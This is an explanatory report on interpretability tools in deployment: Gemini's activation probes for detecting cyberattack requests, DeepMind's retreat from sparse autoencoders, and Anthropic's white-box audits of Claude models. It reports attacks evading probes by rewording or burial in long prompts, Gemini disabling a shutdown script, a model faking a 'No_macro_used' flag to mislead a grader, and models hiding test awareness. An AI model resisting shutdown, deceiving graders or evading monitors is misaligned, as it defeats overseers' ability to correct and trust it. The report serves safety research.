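Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The language model doesn't change, so engineers can reuse the stored activations to try many classifiers. Kramár and colleagues list only 3,175 training examples. They trained each classifier design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on examples not used for training.

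Finally, the engineers choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and false alarms would affect many innocent users. With an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks even less, one probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With the final weighting, the same design flagged 0.7% and missed 9%.

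A probe adds only a little arithmetic for each token because it uses activations that Gemini already computes to answer the user. A language model used as a monitor has to process the whole conversation again, which could double the total computation if it is as large as the model it monitors. For comparison, Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters, while the company's Beam model uses about 23 billion for each token.

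### Attacks lost in long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory. They therefore trained most of their probes on short examples and tested whether the probes also worked on long ones. They made long attacks by surrounding short harmful requests with large amounts of ordinary code.

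The existing designs missed most of the long attacks. A probe that averaged the scores of all tokens missed 99% of them, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight in the average, missed 88%.

Averaging fails when harmless tokens far outnumber the attack's tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token of a 100-token attack scores +10 and each token of harmless code scores −1. If the prompt also contains 100 tokens of code, the average is +4.5, and the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the attack.

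One solution is to look for the worst passage instead of averaging over the whole input. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. In the example, that result is +10 no matter how much code surrounds the attack.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens and any of them could get a stray high score. One design added up the highest token scores from 20 scorers. It caught essentially all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging scores over ten tokens smooths out some of these stray scores.

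The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at similar ideas, including taking a maximum. Its best design did about as well as the selected probe.

This table compares four monitors on prompts that the researchers hadn't used for training:

| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
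|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
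| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks reworded to avoid detection | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe solved most of the problem with long prompts, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn and reworded attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The weighted total error was 2.64% for the selected probe, 6.18% for the averaging probe and 2.04% for Flash.

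Some of the test sets were small. The researchers had 2,147 long attacks but excluded 1,711 because the same harmful requests appeared in the training data, which left 436. The false-alarm rates for longer harmless conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably had 61 conversations, and the selected probe's 11.5% would be seven false alarms. The older designs did far too badly on long prompts for chance to explain it, but chance could explain the smaller differences between the better monitors.

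### Pairing the probe with a language model

A language model is slower and more expensive than a probe but handles some unfamiliar attacks better. Engineers can combine the two in a cascade, which uses the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for that score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them using written instructions on what to look for.

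The average cost per prompt is then

cost = probe cost + (share sent to the language model × language model's cost)

The probe costs so little to run that the cascade's total cost depends almost entirely on the share of prompts sent to Flash. Kramár and colleagues put that total at about one-fiftieth of the cost of checking every prompt with Flash. They give the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same to check, one-fiftieth would imply 2%, so the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, or the 8% figure may be out of date.

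The cascade also made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone. It can do so because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong, for example about harmless security questions. But the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that Google can get about the same accuracy for far less money. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage didn't help.

### What Google put into production

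Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" Google DeepMind's recent deployment of probes against cyber misuse, and that these probes run in public versions of Gemini. They thank a Google team called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to the product. They don't say which design Google chose, whether the product also uses the cascade, or what happens after an alarm. The error rates above are therefore for research probes, and the rates in Gemini may differ.

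Google calls its deployment of probes in Gemini successful but gives no figures from real traffic, such as the number of alarms or how many were correct. FindBugs also ran automatically at Google, but most engineers ignored its results. A probe's results are less likely to be ignored because software can act on its score, but only Google knows how often this stops an attack.

### Cost against language-model monitors

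*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) also reports large savings. Its probes, trained to recognise high-stakes conversations, performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors and needed about a millionth of the computation. Google's researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The two groups compared their probes with different monitors, so the gap between their estimates means little.

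These ratios don't include the work of running a probe inside a busy service. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that most software for reading activations is for offline research and doesn't work in the systems that serve users. Alfano and colleagues built their probe into two such systems and measured the effect in one, with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but meant paying for a fifth processor.

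A monitor that uses less compute may also raise more false alarms. In Alfano and colleagues' main test, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model, caught 72.7%. But of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token.

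### Probes at other developers

Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that a simple probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. They also reported that probes worked well as the first of two stages. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a probe and needs an eighth of the computation of a similar cascade without one. People spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the defences, and nobody found a single method that reliably got detailed answers to all the test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers describe these defences as ready for production.

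OpenAI also uses probes, as part of a layered system that monitors its internal use of AI agents for unauthorised behaviour (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Probes are "Layer 0". The next layer is a language model that reviews activity, followed by an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

Probes have also spread beyond the developers of the largest models. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses them to detect personal data, according to *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* by Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked on the project. These probes use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. Goodfire says they cost between a five-hundredth and a tenth as much as using a language model with comparable accuracy.

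### Ten million conversations

A second stage helps most when the problem is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A more careful check then examines everything the probe flagged, keeping 90% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
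|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the probe | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If each review takes five minutes, people would need more than 8,000 hours to review all the probe's alarms, but less than 16 hours to review those that remain after the second check. Adding the second check means missing nine more attacks. Because the probe screens conversations first, the more careful second check runs on only 1% of them. If it examined all 10 million conversations without a probe, it would find 90 harmful ones but raise about 10,000 false alarms and cost around 100 times as much.

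This example differs slightly from Google's cascade, in which the highest-scoring prompts skip the language model. At 46% precision, 54% of alarms are false, which exceeds the 10% limit that Google sets for warnings in code review. That rate might still be acceptable if a trained reviewer sees the alarms, but not if each one automatically closes a user's account.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently, so the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the probe flagged than any other harmless conversation. That is optimistic, because some harmless conversations resemble attacks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of short, harmless questions about security. If all the probe's false alarms were questions of that kind and the second check flagged 14% of them, about 14,000 would remain, and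 only 0.6% of the final alarms would be correct.

A second stage can help even if its errors aren't fully independent of the probe's. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a post about McKenzie and colleagues' work, reports that adding a language model weaker than the probe still improved the results. The two must therefore have made some different mistakes. Before relying on a calculation like this one, a developer should measure the overlap by running the second stage on a sample of the probe's actual false alarms.

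### Why probes suited Google's engineers

Google already wanted to stop people from using Gemini for cyberattacks, and language models could monitor for this but were expensive. Engineers could run a probe and a language model on the same prompts and compare their errors and costs, so a team proposing a probe didn't have to persuade anyone that understanding a model's internals was worthwhile. Formal methods had a similar advantage at Amazon when they made a database faster as well as safer.

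The job was also narrow enough for security experts to label examples. Those labels let engineers train the probe and find faults, such as the failure on long prompts, before release. Once in place, a probe runs on every conversation, so nobody has to remember to use it.

These advantages disappear when a developer doesn't know what to look for or has no examples of it. Probes also need maintenance. Alfano and colleagues note that their probe implements one fixed policy for one model. A developer releasing a new model can probably reuse the labelled conversations, but has to collect new activations and retrain the probe.

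### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

One could object that Gemini's probes aren't a success for interpretability because they classify without explaining. An engineer can't tell from a high score how the model understood the request or what it would do next. The engineer can treat activations as useful input, much as someone building a spam filter treats the words of an email. A probe may not even detect quite the intended property. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency".

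Researchers can investigate what a probe has found. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developer wanted, for example by copying the answer. The researchers found the signal using simple examples of code, then searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests. This suggests the signal concerns gaming a measure in general, not just something peculiar to the code. But the search was a separate investigation, and a developer could have used the probe without it.

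Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. If the result holds, developers have a reason to use activations even where they could afford a language model.

Explaining what parts of a model do may not help with a task that has plenty of labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons (small units within a model) by working out what activated them and how they affected the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for helping an auditor find hidden behaviours, a task with no labels to train on.

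Probes seem to qualify as a limited form of interpretability, since a successful probe shows that a small classifier can extract information about some property from a model's activations. A probe alarm that stops an answer also meets Orgad and colleagues' test for actionable findings. But Google had reason to adopt probes simply because they need little compute, and its researchers were turning away from sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to explain more. The use of probes in Gemini is therefore strong evidence of demand for monitoring that needs little compute, but only weak evidence of demand for explanations.

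## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

János Kramár, who helped develop Gemini's probes, also belonged to a Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team hoped to learn far more from SAEs than from a probe's score. In March 2025 it announced it was giving SAEs lower priority, partly because ordinary probes had detected harmful requests better than SAEs had.

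### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of its features. Most of the strengths are zero. Each feature also has a fixed list of numbers as long as x. The SAE multiplies each list by its feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts the SAE to make this total small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

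The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the number of active features. Suppose an SAE could reconstruct an activation with three features and an error of 10, or with 20 features and an error of 2. If λ is 1, the totals are 13 and 22, so training favours three features. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 10.3 and 4, so it favours 20 features. A higher λ leaves people fewer features to read but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

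SAE features start out unlabeled, and there can be over 100,000 of them, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They give the model texts that activate a feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and it describes what distinguishes them. To test the label, the researchers give the model new texts and have it estimate how strongly each one activates the feature. The label's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations.

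An average of these scores can mislead. An SAE might have thousands of easily labelled features, each active only for one rare pair of words, plus a few unintelligible features that do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, although most of what it represents would remain unexplained. DeepMind's team therefore recommends also weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

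The team had hoped SAEs would provide a readable version of any activation. With a complete and accurate list of the concepts a model was using, an auditor could look for deception that never appeared in the model's answers. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE's features with, so for the first half of 2024 they mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said he hadn't learned much in that time.

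Later work confirmed that reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the team's results in March 2025, reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with a problem as hard as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of recognising prompts from users who want help causing harm, because people outside interpretability cared about it and the team could measure success objectively.

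They also expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do this.

The researchers trained the probes on harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also created some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data.

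All the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model. The researchers evaluated each method by AUROC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | over 0.999 |
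| Best single SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on activations | 0.048 lower than on activations |

The last row shows that the SAE had lost useful information. If the 0.048 is a difference in AUROC, as it appears to be, a harmless prompt would outrank a harmful one in about 5% of random pairs, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the original activations.

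Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text instead of chatbot conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have done well by detecting questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. That probably helped the linear probe too, so the results somewhat understate the value of SAEs.

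### What the test could show

The linear probe's nearly perfect score left no room for an SAE to beat it. But an SAE could have matched it, and the researchers would have found even a close result encouraging.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understood, a probe using a few of those concepts might not work better on new prompts. "Harmful intent" could depend on many concepts at once, or on what the people who labelled the data happened to consider harmful.

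Smith and colleagues partly agreed, having become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They thought the result most likely had several causes: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, their SAEs may have missed some relevant concepts, and SAEs can also have features for accidental patterns. The test is therefore good evidence against using these SAEs as detectors, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts.

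The team said it would not have changed direction because of this result alone. Other researchers had found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge. The features also had problems, such as failing to activate on some texts that matched their labels. The clearest successes involved rather contrived tasks, such as recognising a type of computer code. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses for them shouldn't be so hard to find.

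*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing when they found a stronger baseline. They could also find faults in datasets without using SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent.

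### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025 the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and instead chose research by starting from a safety problem. One such problem is stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't study future models, so they choose a proxy task, a task on a current model that should indicate progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop a new method only if those fail.

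The team used this approach to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. In the experiment, the model solved maths problems in a computer terminal. A message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for its next problem, but the model could prevent this by disabling a script. It sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

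The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. They then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and Gemini always complied, as this explanation predicted. They stopped there, without examining its activations. The result is good evidence for their explanation of Gemini's behaviour, but the explanation may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

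The team still allows research that starts from curiosity, but tries to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable. The team also warns that researchers can do well on a proxy task without solving the real problem. A lie detector that only recognises phrases such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poorly chosen test but miss a model that lies more carefully.

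### What the team had gained by late 2026

The clearest practical gain is in monitoring. After the 2025 test, Smith and colleagues predicted that developers could use linear probes to monitor models with little compute, and Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

Other results concern finding and explaining unwanted behaviour. The team read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some evaluation awareness, which Google briefly discussed in the model's safety report. Research updates listed by Josh Engels, a team member, report that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. They also report that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model imitates example responses. The second finding helps developers narrow down which training data to change, and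 a later update looks at filtering out some of the examples.

The team has also worked on models whose reasoning is harder to read. DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model, produces text by refining it over many steps, and passes lists of numbers as well as words from one step to the next. If nobody can interpret those numbers, much of the model's reasoning could be hidden. The team investigated this possibility in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). Nanda and collaborators also released WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that test how well a tool can put a model's intermediate calculations into words. It could help measure how often tools like natural language autoencoders are wrong.

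Few of these projects depend on SAEs, and several don't use a model's internals at all. The list is respectable for about a year and a half of work, but it comes from the team itself, and nobody knows what the team would have found if it had continued with SAEs. It is also unclear how much other teams at Google have used the results, apart from the probes and the safety report.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

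Some critics thought the original aim was a mistake. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through the parts and processes inside it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), co-written by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that large models are too complex to explain this way. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

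The article also argues that any explanation of a large model short enough for people to use must leave out many unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The model's weights can fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a much smaller model should be able to do the same things.

This is a convincing argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a less convincing one against explaining a single failure. OpenSSL is a large library, but a few sentences are enough to explain its Heartbleed bug. Some failures of AI models may be equally simple, as Gemini's confusion about shutdown seems to have been, though others may result from thousands of small influences.

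Hendrycks and his co-author also cite earlier interpretability results that held up poorly under further testing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. A neuron in a language model seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. A months-long DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model found components involved in one task, but those components explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

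The article describes the returns as "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in 2025, given how well linear probes worked. But the authors do recommend using a model's internals in some ways, such as studying patterns across many neurons and using them to control the model's behaviour. Probes are closer to that approach than to explaining a model part by part, so their success in Gemini doesn't refute the article. Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" when DeepMind's team announced its new approach.

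### Critics who wanted more basic science

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had nearly the opposite worry. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will be useful steers them away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

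DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They think the field already does more basic research than it needs, because researchers enjoy it. This claim is hard to check, and the team admits it can't easily tell how many people are still trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, adds that comparisons with simpler methods can push out work that aims at understanding. Examining a model's internals takes extra effort, so a project may fail the comparison even if researchers learn something new from it. This is a real risk if every proxy task is about detecting or changing behaviour. But a task can also test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a goal deliberately hidden in a model.

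Recent work at Goodfire gives some support to people who want to keep the ambitious aim. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers misread such examples, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly found that people can concisely describe neurons in language models and predict when they will be active. Cammarata calls the larger claim a working hypothesis, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. If the claim is right, SAEs were unnecessary, and their failure is little evidence about whether researchers can understand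 models.

### What DeepMind abandoned

The team kept SAEs as a tool. In December 2025, the same month it set out its pragmatic approach, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't expected. Anthropic has used them this way in its audits of Claude.

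The team did abandon SAEs for detecting concepts that researchers can already define and label. The evidence for that decision is strong, because linear probes did better on the same model and data, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on many other datasets.

The team's most important change was to give up the aim of completely reverse-engineering a model. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. The experiments support this change much less directly. A method can be bad at classifying prompts and still be a step towards understanding a model, and the team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with more time. It changed its aim mainly because it was disappointed with the field's progress and believes very powerful AI may arrive too soon to wait.

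Facebook's RacerD team made a similar choice when it gave up its planned proof, but Facebook engineers had asked for the team's help and were waiting to use the result. DeepMind's researchers mostly choose their own proxy tasks, so a method's success on one doesn't show that anyone developing Gemini will adopt it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change for somewhat different reasons. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to one of Nanda's 2026 posts, OpenAI's Astra could do about seven arithmetic steps in a row without written reasoning, compared with about four for the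 next best models. DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what it wrote. Simple methods like this will fail more often as models write down less of their reasoning, and researchers will have more reason to study their internals.

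## Interpretability in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Before Anthropic releases a new Claude model, its researchers examine the model's activations as well as its behaviour, partly because Claude can recognise a test without saying so, which makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring. Anthropic's auditors may have only a strange transcript and no idea what caused it, so they need tools that suggest where to look. Google's probes, by contrast, detect one kind of request that engineers have already defined and labelled.

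### White-box analysis in the system cards

Anthropic's September 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The audit used steering, which means adding a list of numbers to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Anthropic examined evaluation awareness again for Opus 4.5 that November. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers found a suitable list for Opus 4.6. They compared the model's activations on two similar prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. Subtracting the difference should make the model act more as if it were not being tested. If it then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

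With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic extended white-box analysis to training. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and checked them for SAE features linked to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary from the same set, lists labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

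The audit found that Mythos Preview often recognised tests without saying so. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. An NLA also revealed signs of cheating in a training transcript. The task forbade macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code), but the model used one anyway and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to "True". The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing to that effect.

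Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested, and its deceptive behaviour increased more than any earlier model's had. Anthropic called this result moderately concerning but went ahead with the release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, devotes about four of its more than 200 pages to white-box analysis. These pages appear under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", so Anthropic treats the analysis partly as a check on its other tests. The executive summary describes the model's behaviour in tests and in use at Anthropic, but includes no findings from its internals. In the same summary, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low"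 to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. That change was based on behaviour rather than white-box evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later.

Recent audits summarise internal evaluation awareness as a percentage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the method from the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the evidence connects the model's awareness to something it chose to do.

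| Model | Released in 2026 | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 43% |

The 29% for Mythos Preview may not be comparable, since it counted any internal sign of awareness.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA contains two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an activation h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It then writes an explanation z of four or five short passages. The second, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces ĥ, an estimate of h.

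Training tries to make the average reconstruction error small:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always guessed the average, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the NLA would score 0.7. The paper's NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8.

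Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. After this first stage, the share is about 0.3 to 0.4.

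In the second stage, the two copies train together without any model descriptions to imitate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the share of variance explained went up. To check for a hidden code in the final NLAs, the researchers reordered the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

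A share of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of an explanation's claims are true. As training went on, false claims about the text stayed about as common, and the writing got worse.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation describes something the model uses. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and it normally rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". The NLA's explanations already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the explanation to fit a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model by the difference between them. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd, but the result is good evidence that the model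 had planned its rhyme.

### The Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but that probably wasn't why the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

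They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to another language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish). In each, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model began to use it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random.

The model seemed to be looking for signs that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A model trained on such examples would learn to infer the original language from small clues in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

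The obvious repair is to remove those examples or translate the responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't describe the repair or report the rate of language switching before and after it, so their account doesn't show that correcting the data solved the whole problem. But anyone with access to the data can confirm the discovery without trusting the NLA, by seeing that a prompt is in English and its response is in Russian, just as a developer can confirm a crash without trusting the fuzzer that found it.

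A simple program that compared the languages of each prompt and its response could have found the same examples with much less compute. But someone would have had to think of running it, and it would also have flagged many legitimate examples, such as translation requests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. That seems a fair argument for using NLAs when nobody has a good hypothesis.

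They describe a similar case in which Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 even though its own calculations repeatedly gave 24. They had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

### False explanations

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. For the couplet about the carrot, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text did not mention. Broad claims about a text's subject were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations mainly for recurring themes.

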